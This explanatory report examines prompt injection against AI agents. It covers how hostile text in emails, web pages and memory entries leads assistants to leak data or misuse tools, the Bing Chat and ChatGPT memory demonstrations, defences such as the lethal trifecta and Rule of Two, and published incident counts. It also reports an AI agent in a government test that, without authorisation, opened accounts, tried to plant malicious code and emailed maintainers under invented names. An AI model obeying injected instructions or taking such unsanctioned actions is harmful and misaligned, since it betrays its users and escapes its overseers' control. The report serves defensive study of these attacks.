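# Prompt injection in real AI incidents: how text alone causes damage, how often, and at what cost

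## What prompt injection is and how it reaches an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model act against the wishes of the software's developers or users. The attacker needs no stolen password or malware. One sentence in an email can be enough if the model that reads the email can also send messages, spend money or change files.

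Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, when it mostly produced jokes because models could do little except write text. Companies have since connected models to mailboxes, browsers, code repositories and payment systems. The same trick can now cost people money, as it did in the theft that involved xAI's chatbot Grok and Bankr, an AI agent that controls crypto wallets. It is far less clear how often this happens and how much it costs than how it works, partly because people use the term for several different things.

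### Models, tools and the context window

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, then train it further to follow instructions. Before each reply, the model receives a single sequence of text, called the context window, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the software has added. The model has no other information specific to the current task.

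Programmers build products on language models by joining pieces of text. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) gives a minimal example in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a complete translation service built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The developer writes one fixed line that asks for a translation from English to Spanish. The software adds the user's sentence after that line and sends the combined text to the model, which returns the Spanish. The user may never see the developer's line, but the model receives it and the user's sentence as one text.

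A tool is a function that a model can call, for example to search a mailbox or make a payment, by writing out the function's name and the details in an agreed format. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, adopted almost exactly this definition after years of avoiding the word; he had once collected 211 competing definitions from Twitter users. Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had offered "models using tools in a loop" at a workshop Willison attended that May. In business, the word often means a replacement for a member of staff, but the narrow definition is the useful one for security because the tools limit the damage an agent can do and the loop lets outside text reach the model.

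### One trip round the loop

Suppose that Maria has an email assistant and asks it to summarise the latest message from her caterer.

1. The assistant's software builds the context. The developer's instructions go at the top: what the assistant is for, which tools it has (search mail, read a message, send a message) and how to call them. Maria's request goes underneath.
2. The model receives this sequence and writes a call to the tool that reads messages. It does not open the mailbox itself. The surrounding software, which programmers call the harness, recognises the call and runs it.
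3. The harness fetches the caterer's message and adds its text to the end of the sequence.
4. The model receives the whole sequence again, now longer, and writes what comes next. This may be another tool call or the summary.
5. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it and the loop goes round again. If it is the summary, the loop stops and Maria reads it.

Earlier steps stay in the sequence and, as Willison points out, serve as the agent's short-term memory. The model can continue the task at step 4 only because the sequence still contains the record of steps 1 to 3.

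Hostile text enters at step 3. The caterer's message might contain a menu, a price and, at the bottom, a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to end the summary with a fact about penguins. Neither Maria nor the developer asked for this, but the line is now in the same sequence as their instructions, in similar English, and nothing there reliably marks it as text to summarise rather than an instruction to follow. A well-behaved model will ignore the request or tell Maria about it. If the model adds the penguin fact as asked, the caterer's prompt injection has succeeded.

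The penguin line does little harm, but an injected line can do more when it asks the model to use a tool. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, imagines an assistant called Marvin whose owner receives an email addressed, in effect, to Marvin. The email tells Marvin to find any password-reset messages, forward them to a stranger and then delete the evidence. The steps are the same as in Maria's case, except that at step 4 the model writes a call to the tool that sends mail. A harness that checks only the call's format will run it. The owner may see only an ordinary summary.

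Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024 a Twitter user called deepfates built a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the manual of a program Willison had written. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil with opinions about snacks. The chatbot searched the manual for the passages most similar to each question and put them into the context along with it. This kind of search always returns something, however poor the match. The closest match for the meaning of life was a release note containing an example command that told a model to pretend to be a gerbil. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. He also reports a similar error in speech software. OpenAI's Jeff Harris said that one of the company's earlier audio models, when told to read out a question about the capital of Italy, would often say "Rome" instead.

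### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person talking to the model types the text. In indirect injection, the text arrives inside something that the model fetches or is given, such as a web page, an email or a bug report. The security organisation OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, draws the same division in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), and adds that a user can set off unwanted behaviour through direct injection without meaning to.

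Direct and indirect injection differ most in whom they harm. A direct attacker types the malicious text into the software and usually targets the company that runs it. Indirect injection harms the user, such as Maria, who typed nothing wrong and may never see the line that misdirected her assistant.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) attribute indirect prompt injection to developers' instructions and other people's data sharing one natural-language context with no reliable boundary between them. They note that a malicious page can bias the answers of an agent that browses the web, but it can also influence which pages the agent visits and which tools it selects, or expose private context.

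### Where the idea came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter. He asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text was an order to ignore the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must on no account listen to them, but GPT-3 output the taunt again.

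Willison wrote this up on 12 September and proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever the user typed into a field such as the name. An attacker who types a piece of SQL there can make the database delete a table. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) traced both attacks to software that treats a user's data as an instruction. Sending the command and the data separately prevents SQL injection, but four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew of no reliable equivalent. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, still called the problem unsolved in October 2025. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*,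 Willison (2026) judges that training has since made the best models much harder to fool, but he still advises against using one where an injection could do irreversible damage.

Goodside made prompt injection famous, but the company Preamble probably discovered it earlier and did not publicise it at first, according to Schulhoff (2024) in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*.

The first well-known case outside an experiment came within days. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. People began tweeting at it to ignore its instructions. The bot posted those instructions publicly, including the one to show a positive attitude towards remote work. When somebody asked it to threaten the president, it replied that it would overthrow him if he did not support remote work. The AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection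 attacks against GPT-3* (2022) lists the episode under Incident 352. This was direct injection, and the only recorded harm to the company was embarrassment.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic treatment of indirect prompt injection that February, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They studied hostile prompts written by someone other than the user and listed ways the text could reach a model. Until then, people had assumed that the user wrote the hostile prompt. An attacker can leave the text on a website or in a code package for a model to retrieve, and may push the site up the search rankings to make retrieval more likely. An attacker can also email it to a chosen target. A short injection can contain an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and a model that accepts images can take in instructions from a picture.

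Another attack partly fits both definitions. A website secretly adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes it all into ChatGPT. This is technically direct injection, because the user enters the text. But the attacker wrote it and the user is the victim, so in practice it is much closer to the caterer's email.

To test this, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on two OpenAI models, the later of which was GPT-4. It could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so the attacks could not reach a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They put their instructions in a comment in a test page's source code, where the browser would not display them, and kept the page on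 their own machine so the public could not come across it.

Bing Chat followed the comments in the page. One was an instruction to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, with no method given. When a researcher asked about tomorrow's weather, the chatbot answered, then asked about their plans for the day and then their work. When the researcher said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name, and later it pressed them to follow a link with a "code" made from the name. Microsoft had a filter that ended the session when a user typed known attack phrasing, but similar phrasing in the page got through.

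An email could make the mock assistant forward the injection to everyone in the address book, which is how a computer worm spreads. In another run, the assistant saved part of the injection in its notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation. It then read the note and followed the attacker's instructions again.

Greshake and colleagues' attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, was weaker. A comment in an imported package could influence the suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on context and was much smaller in larger programs. They present all their attacks as worked examples, without success rates. They showed that the route existed in a product with real users, but their experiments could not determine whether anyone was using it against those users.

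### Which events count as prompt injection incidents

An event counts as a prompt injection incident if untrusted text changed what an agent did and that action caused harm. Text is untrusted if it came from someone with no authority to direct the agent in that matter. For example, Maria's caterer may tell her the price of the fish but has no authority to give her assistant orders.

The penguin fact fails this test because it caused no harm. A malicious instruction that the model ignored also fails, and counts only as an attempt, because it didn't change what the agent did. A researcher who attacks their own test account has demonstrated a flaw, but nobody has been harmed yet. For a real loss, the best evidence is the injected text and a log of what the agent did before and after reading it. If both are missing, a claim of prompt injection is a guess, though sometimes a good one.

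Prompt injection is most often confused with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disregard the safety rules its makers trained into it, for instance so that it explains how to make napalm. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if the software joined trusted and untrusted text. A jailbroken model does what its own user wants against its maker's wishes, whereas an injection makes the model do what a stranger wants. A filter trained on jailbreaks may well stop the napalm request but let through a polite email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures, because the email looks harmless unless one knows who sent it.

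Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. OWASP counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST placed it under direct injection in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Willison called this a misclassification in January 2024, in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers direct and indirect injection and adds the security of agents. Schulhoff also treated jailbreaking as a subset of injection until a conversation on X changed his mind.

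Prompt injection and jailbreaking do overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the developer's instructions, so text that overrides those instructions is both an injection and a jailbreak. Attackers also use jailbreak techniques to get injections past a model's defences. But Willison's distinction is more useful for measuring damage, because a tally based on OWASP's definition can include episodes in which a user extracted forbidden text and no agent did anything.

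If a thief logs in as Maria with a stolen password and tells her assistant to forward her mail, that isn't prompt injection. The assistant is following instructions that appear to come from its owner, through the channel meant for its owner. The security failure is in the login, and a new password fixes it. But if an injected email makes the agent hand over a password and the thief uses it a week later, that does count as prompt injection, because the loss results from what the agent did in response to the email.

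Agents also do damage when no attacker is involved, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database. Willison treats this as a separate safety problem from injection. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran agents on two hacking challenges, with internet access and with the developers' safety classifiers for hacking switched off. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account, tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project and emailed the maintainers under invented names.

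The agent chose the attack as a way of solving the challenge. No text from a third party had told it to, so it was not the victim of an injection. It did, however, plant one in a bug report aimed at other people's coding agents. If one of those agents had obeyed and done damage, the case would have counted as a prompt injection incident, with an AI system as the attacker. The institute said that the attempts were unsuccessful and that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody in the real world was harmed.

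When an agent's context window fills up, the software has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that one model in training had added a paragraph to its summary declaring that it had no obligation to governments or corporations. Willison filed this under "self-generated prompt injections". It does not count as prompt injection here, because the text came from the model rather than an outsider and OpenAI saw no difference in what the model did next.

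The other case comes closer to counting as a prompt injection incident. In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which he said worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran some ordinary-looking code, which loaded an attacker's file with the same name as a standard component. A reader pointed out that the agent had never followed a hostile instruction. Willison agreed, and called it a "confused environment attack". The damage came from a program that the computer ran, which is conventional malware. The case would have counted if a note on the website had led the agent to run that file and the file had then harmed someone.

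## Why text alone can cause damage without malware

Malware has to complete four steps to steal from a company. It must get onto one of the company's machines, often as an email attachment. It must run, so somebody has to open the attachment or the thief has to exploit a flaw in software already there. It needs permission to read the files or use the accounts that matter. And it must get the data or money out. Companies have spent decades making each step harder with mail scanners, antivirus software, restricted accounts and firewalls.

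Maria's email assistant removes all four problems for the thief. Anyone can send her a message, and the assistant will read it. The harness runs the tool calls the model writes, so the thief doesn't need to run a program. Maria gave the assistant access to her mailbox when she set it up, and it can already send mail to any address. The thief only has to supply text that makes the model misuse these permissions.

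Antivirus software has no hostile file to find, because the only programs running are ones that Maria or her provider installed. The log shows her assistant reading one message and sending another, which is what she uses it for. Taking away the assistant's permissions would stop the theft but also make it useless to her.

### The confused deputy

Attackers were misusing programs' legitimate permissions long before language models existed. Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into code the machine can run, and name a file for its debugging notes.

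Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe how a customer could make the compiler overwrite the system's billing file with debugging notes. The compiler recorded how much computing time each job used, so it had permission to write to that file. Customers did not, but they could name the billing file as the place to save the notes. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission.

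Nobody had tampered with the compiler. It was acting for both the system and the customer, and it used the system's authority to carry out the customer's request. The episode convinced Hardy that computers needed "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. If customers had needed to supply a capability with the request, nobody could have directed the notes to the billing file, because no customer held a capability for it.

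Maria's assistant is also a deputy. A stranger cannot send mail from her account, but can write to the assistant, which can. The compiler's flaw involved one input, the file name, so a programmer could find and fix it. The assistant's flaw is much harder to fix because its model receives everything through the same input.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" has encouraged people to expect the same fix as for SQL injection. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He wrote that many experienced web-security professionals assumed the two attacks were alike, and he called the comparison dangerous.

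That cure, sending the command and the data separately, is called a parameterised query. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. The program first sends the database the command with a blank for the name. The database interprets the command before it receives the name, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to search for.

This works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one without enforcing any difference between them. As David C puts it, there is only ever "next token". Developers can put markers around the caterer's email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and the instruction are also tokens in the sequence. Training can make the model much more likely to respect them, but without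 the guarantee that a database provides.

The analogy also fails because a model has to be influenced by an email in order to summarise it. The database can compare a customer's name with its records without understanding the name, so the program still works when it treats the name only as data. If the caterer writes that the menu has changed and asks for a reply by Friday, Maria wants that request to affect what the assistant tells her and perhaps what it does next. The assistant couldn't help her with the email if a developer blocked all of the email's influence on it.

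David C lists three kinds of defence under research: detecting injections, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking the data more clearly. He thinks all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He is particularly wary of filters that block known attack phrases, since attackers can reword them in endless ways. He proposes that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool it can call, and ask how much harm that would do. If the harm would be unacceptable, the task may not suit a language model.

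His conclusion covers future models as well as current ones, but he hedges it by saying that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Some designs do guarantee limits on the agent's actions, though not on how the model interprets the text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes one in which the agent makes its whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. Injected text then cannot add a new tool call to the plan, but it may still change the details of a planned one, such as the contents of a message that the agent was going to send anyway. The agent also cannot make a complete plan in advance if Maria asks it to deal with whatever the caterer needs. Nassi and colleagues found that every defence capable of outright prevention made the product significantly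 less useful.

SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. David C says it peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into websites everywhere without protecting them, and became rare only after a decade of leaks led to safer defaults. He fears that companies are now adding language models to most of their software in the same way.

### Which permissions are dangerous together

Developers who cannot make the model reliable can still choose what it is connected to. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker needs data to steal, a way to reach the model, and a way to get the data out.

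The third ability, sending data out, is easy to overlook because an agent can do it without an email tool. If the agent can load an image from a web address, it can put a password into the address, and the website's owner will find the password in the server's records. A link can do the same if the user clicks it. Willison says that when researchers reported such flaws, companies usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took, which left the model as easy to mislead as before.

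Users can also assemble the dangerous combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, encourages people to add tools from different suppliers, each of which may be harmless alone. Even a single tool can supply the whole combination. A GitHub connector could read bug reports written by strangers, read the owner's private code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

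Willison's rule covers data theft. It fits theft of money less well, because an attacker who wants an agent to make a payment does not need it to reveal anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's trifecta, covers both. It lists three properties: an agent can process untrustworthy inputs, reach sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session. If the task requires all three, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

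Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. A spam message contains instructions to collect the inbox's private contents and send them to the attacker. Removing any one of the rule's properties from the bot stops the attack.

| Property removed | Restriction on Email-Bot | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It processes mail only from trusted senders | The spam never enters the context window |
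| Sensitive systems or private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | There is nothing worth stealing |
| Changes or external communication | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The message to the attacker does not go out |

Each restriction has a weak point. A thief may control a trusted friend's account, and Meta warns that a user may confirm an action without reading it. The rule also depends on how broadly "sensitive" is defined. An agent that reads the web and posts to its owner's public account may hold no private data, but a stranger could still make it post something defamatory. Meta says the rule targets the most severe outcomes and does not replace the older principle of giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

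An agent that controls a wallet needs only one untrusted message to have all three properties. Its payment tool already accounts for the other two, because it gives the agent access to a sensitive system and lets it make changes.

### What the government guidance advises

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint advice on agents, written with five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced it on 30 April 2026, and CISA (2026), the US agency for civilian cyber security, did so the next day.

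The agencies' document mentions prompt injection five times, always briefly. The agencies describe it as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and give the example of a phishing email that persuades a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. They note that a web search can bring injected text into the context window, and that injection can make agents take unauthorised actions. They also say that adding data from tools and memory to the context greatly increases the opportunities for attack. Finally, they recommend filters against prompt injection, among other input controls that they say can "partially mitigate" the risks.

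The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give much more space to privileges, which they say directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce. In one of their invented scenarios, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change, so the company discovers the fraud late. In another scenario, a malicious employee outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

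They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. A person should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also recommend that agents consider how far to trust each source of data when making decisions. This is harder to reconcile with David C's argument, although his own organisation is a co-author. A model may judge sources well most of the time, but the attacker is trying to influence that judgement.

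The agencies report no prompt injection incidents, frequencies or losses, and say that information about threats to agents is still developing. The guidance therefore shows what they consider plausible, not how often it happens. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the main point that combining autonomy, tool access and operational privileges can create opportunities for prompt injection and several other failures.

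### Putting the factors together

An injected text causes a loss only if an agent reads it, the model complies, the agent has the necessary permission and no check stops the action. The expected loss is a product:

**expected loss = injected texts read × compliance rate × share of agents with the needed permission × share not stopped by a check × loss per action**

The compliance rate is the share of trials in which a model carries out the injected instruction. "Texts read" counts each reading separately, so one web page that 500 agents read counts 500 times.

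In a hypothetical example, agents read injected texts 10,000 times, and the model complies 1% of the time, or in 100 cases. In half of those cases, the agent has the permission required for the attack, which leaves 50. Checks stop a fifth of the attempted actions, so 40 succeed. If each costs the victim $5, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $5 = $200.

Now suppose an attacker finds one agent that can empty a wallet holding $150,000. A single success would cost as much as 750 of those campaigns. At the same 1% compliance rate and with the same check, one attempt has an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × $150,000 = $1,200, six times the loss from all 10,000 readings. Most attempts would fail and cause no loss, so the average loss can look small for years and then rise sharply after one theft.

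The factors are also not independent. Each share must be measured among the cases left after the previous step, and attackers choose their targets. Multiplying the overall averages will understate the loss if the agents with the largest wallets also run on the models that are easiest to mislead, and overstate it if the owners of those agents defend them better.

A targeted attacker can also try again. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. In the example above, such a filter would cut the expected loss from $200 to $12.50 by letting through 5% of the actions instead of 80%. But an attacker targeting the wallet can send 20 different versions of the text. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls,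 because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining the text.

Developers can act on any factor, but some are more dependable than others. Controlled tests show that how often a model obeys injected instructions varies with the model and the wording of the attack. A spending limit enforced by ordinary software works the same regardless of what the model has read. OpenAI similarly advises companies that authorisation controls must remain effective when the agent is mistaken.

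The formula also helps explain why different kinds of evidence seem to indicate different levels of danger. A web scan can count published injected texts, but not how many of them an agent with useful permissions has read. A laboratory test mainly estimates the compliance rate. A theft report gives the loss from one successful action, but not the number of failures before it.

### How much code an attack involves

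Attacks described as "without malware" vary considerably. In the simplest kind, injected text makes an agent misuse tools it already has. For example, an email can lead an assistant to reveal private messages, or a chat message can lead an agent to transfer money. The attacker writes no code, and the agent runs none beyond its normal tools. The damage is limited to what those tools can do, so an assistant that can only read and send mail cannot delete a database.

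That limit largely disappears when text makes an agent write or run commands. Coding agents often have a terminal, which lets them do almost anything their user can do on the computer. The attacker may still write only English, because the agent can supply the commands. According to Nassi and colleagues, researchers showed in August 2025 that text in a code file, bug report or web page could make GitHub Copilot run commands. Antivirus software may still detect nothing unusual, since programmers run commands all day.

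Injected text can also lead to ordinary malware. Nassi and colleagues cite two demonstrations by Johann Rehberger, one against Anthropic's Claude while it was operating a computer and one against Devin, a coding agent. In each, a web page led the agent to run a malicious program, which the attacker then controlled over the internet without the model's involvement. The attack on Cline, another coding tool, likewise began with injected text and ended in a tampered software release. The injection made these attacks possible, but the damage came from software, which conventional defences had a chance to detect.

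Strictly speaking, only the misuse of existing tools shows that text alone can do damage, while the other cases show that text can replace the usual means of gaining access.

### The promptware argument

Nassi and colleagues argue that the injected text is itself a new kind of malware, because the attacks increasingly proceed in stages, as conventional malware does. They call it "promptware", which they define as any input given to an application built on a language model in order to misuse the application's permissions. Security teams already describe malware with a "kill chain", a list of the steps an attacker must complete, so that they can try to stop an attack at more than one step.

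The first version of their paper, in January 2026, had five stages. A revision, with Feldman as a fourth author, has seven:

1. **Initial access.** The injected text enters the context window.
2. **Privilege escalation.** The text gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. This is jailbreaking.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The text makes the model find out which files and tools the application can reach.
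4. **Persistence.** The text survives the session, for example in the assistant's saved memories.
5. **Command and control.** The saved text makes the model fetch new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other applications, users or devices.
7. **Actions on objective.** The agent does what the attacker wanted, such as sending out data or money.

An attack can skip stages. In a demonstration against ChatGPT in October 2024, a web page got the model to save an instruction in its long-term memory. Every new conversation then included the instruction, which told ChatGPT to visit a public page and follow whatever it found there. The researcher could give the chatbot new orders at any time by changing the page. This attack used the persistence and command-and-control stages, but it skipped reconnaissance and did not spread.

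Nassi and colleagues applied the seven-stage scheme to 36 "incidents and studies" from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 had four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. They conclude that attacks have grown from simple exploits into campaigns. None of the 36 had more than five stages.

These cases are weak evidence about what criminals do. Nassi and colleagues describe them as prominent or popular but give no rule for choosing them, and most are demonstrations by researchers. Researchers have good reason to publish a more elaborate attack than the last one, even if a simpler attack would be enough for a thief, so the rising number of stages may reflect what gets attention at security conferences. The cases do show what is possible, since many of the demonstrations used real products.

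The revision also counts inconsistently, giving the number of attacks with four or more stages as 21, 15 and 22 in different places. It defines privilege escalation as getting past a model's safety training, but its table of cases also lists entries such as automatic tool use under that heading, where the model may not have refused anything. It cites the trading agent AIXBT's loss of cryptocurrency as financial harm from promptware, but the title of one of its own sources attributes the loss to unauthorised "dashboard access", which would make it a failure of login security on the agent's control panel.

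The claim that injection is only the first stage of an attack needs a similar qualification. Nassi and colleagues concede that initial access is enough if the text asks for something the model would do anyway, such as forwarding an email or making a payment. The most direct thefts therefore need very few of the later stages, because the agent reads the text and acts on it. The claim is still useful to defenders because it directs attention to what happens after an injection succeeds, which has received much less work than keeping injections out and preventing jailbreaks. Nassi and colleagues found three types of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control and none against reconnaissance.

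### Is this just social engineering?

Social engineering is the old practice of deceiving people instead of breaking into machines. A fraudster might call someone and pretend to be from their bank, or pose as the managing director in an email asking the accounts department for an urgent transfer. Neither requires malware. Prompt injection could be described as the same kind of fraud, aimed at an AI system that is easier to deceive than a person.

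Prompt injection resembles social engineering in many ways. Attackers use the same methods on models as on people, including false authority and invented roles, and Nassi and colleagues call some of these techniques social engineering. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, meaning an employee who abuses legitimate access. Because clerks can be fooled, companies have long set payment limits and required a second signature for large sums. The agencies recommend a similar safeguard for agents, with human approval for high-stakes actions.

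But some injections would not fool a human clerk. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in which the security company PromptArmor hid the attack in an online guide, in letters one pixel high. A programmer reading the guide would not have seen the attack, but the agent read it and could be made to collect passwords and code and send them to a malicious site. Even if the text were visible, a human secretary would find a note at the bottom of a menu asking for Maria's password-reset emails absurd, because caterers do not give such orders. A model may recognise this too, but it has to work out who is entitled to give orders from text that the attacker has partly written.

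One poisoned web page can also reach every agent that retrieves it, whereas a telephone fraudster has to deceive clerks one at a time. Wording that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on others. Because the agent's owner may never take part in the conversation, teaching owners to spot suspicious messages helps less than it does against phishing.

A false invoice can illustrate both problems. If Maria asks her assistant to pay the caterer and a thief sends a convincing invoice with his own account number, the assistant might pay it, and so might a careful bookkeeper. Confirming new account numbers by telephone would protect them both. If the invoice instead contains a hidden instruction to send the thief Maria's tax records, the assistant might send them, but a bookkeeper would only pay the bill. The telephone check would not prevent this, because the thief isn't requesting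 payment to a new account. The assistant would need a separate limit on what it can send and to whom.

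## How common such incidents are in published counts

One of the most repeated figures about prompt injection comes from *Top AI Security Incidents* (2025), a report by Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. When it launched the report on 30 July 2025, the company wrote that simple prompts had caused 35% of all real-world AI security incidents, and that some had led to losses of more than $100,000 without anybody writing code.

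The 35% probably describes six cases. On the report's web page, Adversa AI gives the share more precisely, as 35.3%, and puts the share of incidents involving generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) at 70.6%. The same page mentions 16 real-world cases, but no whole number out of 16 makes 35.3%: five would be 31.3% and six would be 37.5%. The launch post mentions 17 case studies, and 17 fits both figures:

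- 6 ÷ 17 = 35.3%
- 12 ÷ 17 = 70.6%

For totals below 100 cases, only 17 and its multiples can produce 35.3%. Adversa AI therefore very likely counted six cases out of 17, though this is still an inference.

Finding six cases in a selected set of 17 does not show that 35% of all incidents belong to this category. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, lists the recruitment bot of September 2022 as number 352, so the 17 cases are far from all the incidents on record. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 17% to 59%, and companies do not pick case studies at random. Reclassifying one case would change the share by about six percentage points.

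The same problem affects Adversa AI's statement that AI security incidents have more than doubled since 2024. With 17 cases from 2023 to 2025, a rise from four to nine would be enough to support that statement.

### The three cases named for the losses

Adversa AI says basic prompt injections caused losses of over $100,000 "across platforms like ElizaOS, AiXBT, and Chevrolet". Only one of the three had a known loss of that size, and prompt injection may not have caused it.

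AIXBT is an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X and had control of a wallet. In March 2025 an attacker took about 55 ether from it, worth roughly $106,000 at the time. The agent's maintainer said that the attacker had got into its control dashboard and queued two malicious replies there, and that the agent's core systems were unaffected. If so, the theft does not count as prompt injection, because the attacker broke into an account, like the thief who logs in with Maria's password. The maintainer has a reason to favor this explanation, since people might lose confidence in the agent if a stranger's post could empty its wallet. But counting the theft as prompt injection would require evidence against the maintainer's account.

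ElizaOS is open-source software for building agents, including agents that trade cryptocurrency. In 2025 researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation showed that an attacker could plant false entries in such an agent's memory. When a user later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address instead. The demonstration exposed a serious flaw, but it does not show that any user lost money.

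The third case involved a chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. In December 2023 a visitor told it to agree with whatever customers said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot agreed. Screenshots spread quickly, and other visitors began playing with the chatbot. The dealer took it down and never sold the car for a dollar. This was a direct injection against a real business, but the chatbot could only write text, so the harm was limited to embarrassment and some staff time.

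The set is so small that correcting the classification changes the share of prompt injections considerably. If AIXBT and ElizaOS are two of the six, AIXBT would remain a security incident but move to another category, and ElizaOS would leave the list because it was a demonstration. That would leave four prompt injections among 16 incidents, or 25% instead of 35%.

### OWASP's comparison of votes with incidents

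Prompt injection is far less prominent in a much larger count. On 3 August 2026 OWASP (2026) published its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, the latest edition of its ranking of security risks in software built on language models. Earlier editions relied on a vote by practitioners. For this edition, OWASP also compared the vote with records of past incidents.

According to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built programs to sort the records into categories, and they found 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, who co-founded the OWASP project on generative AI, said it was the first time in three years that there was enough data to influence the ranking.

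Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, and it ranks first in OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10. Incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, which both cite the OWASP document. The low ranking on incident data is more striking because OWASP also counts jailbreaks as prompt injection.

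Prompt injection could still finish first because the vote supplies three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one-quarter. A simplified 100-point scale shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the voters give prompt injection 100 points and the incident data give it none:

**0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75**

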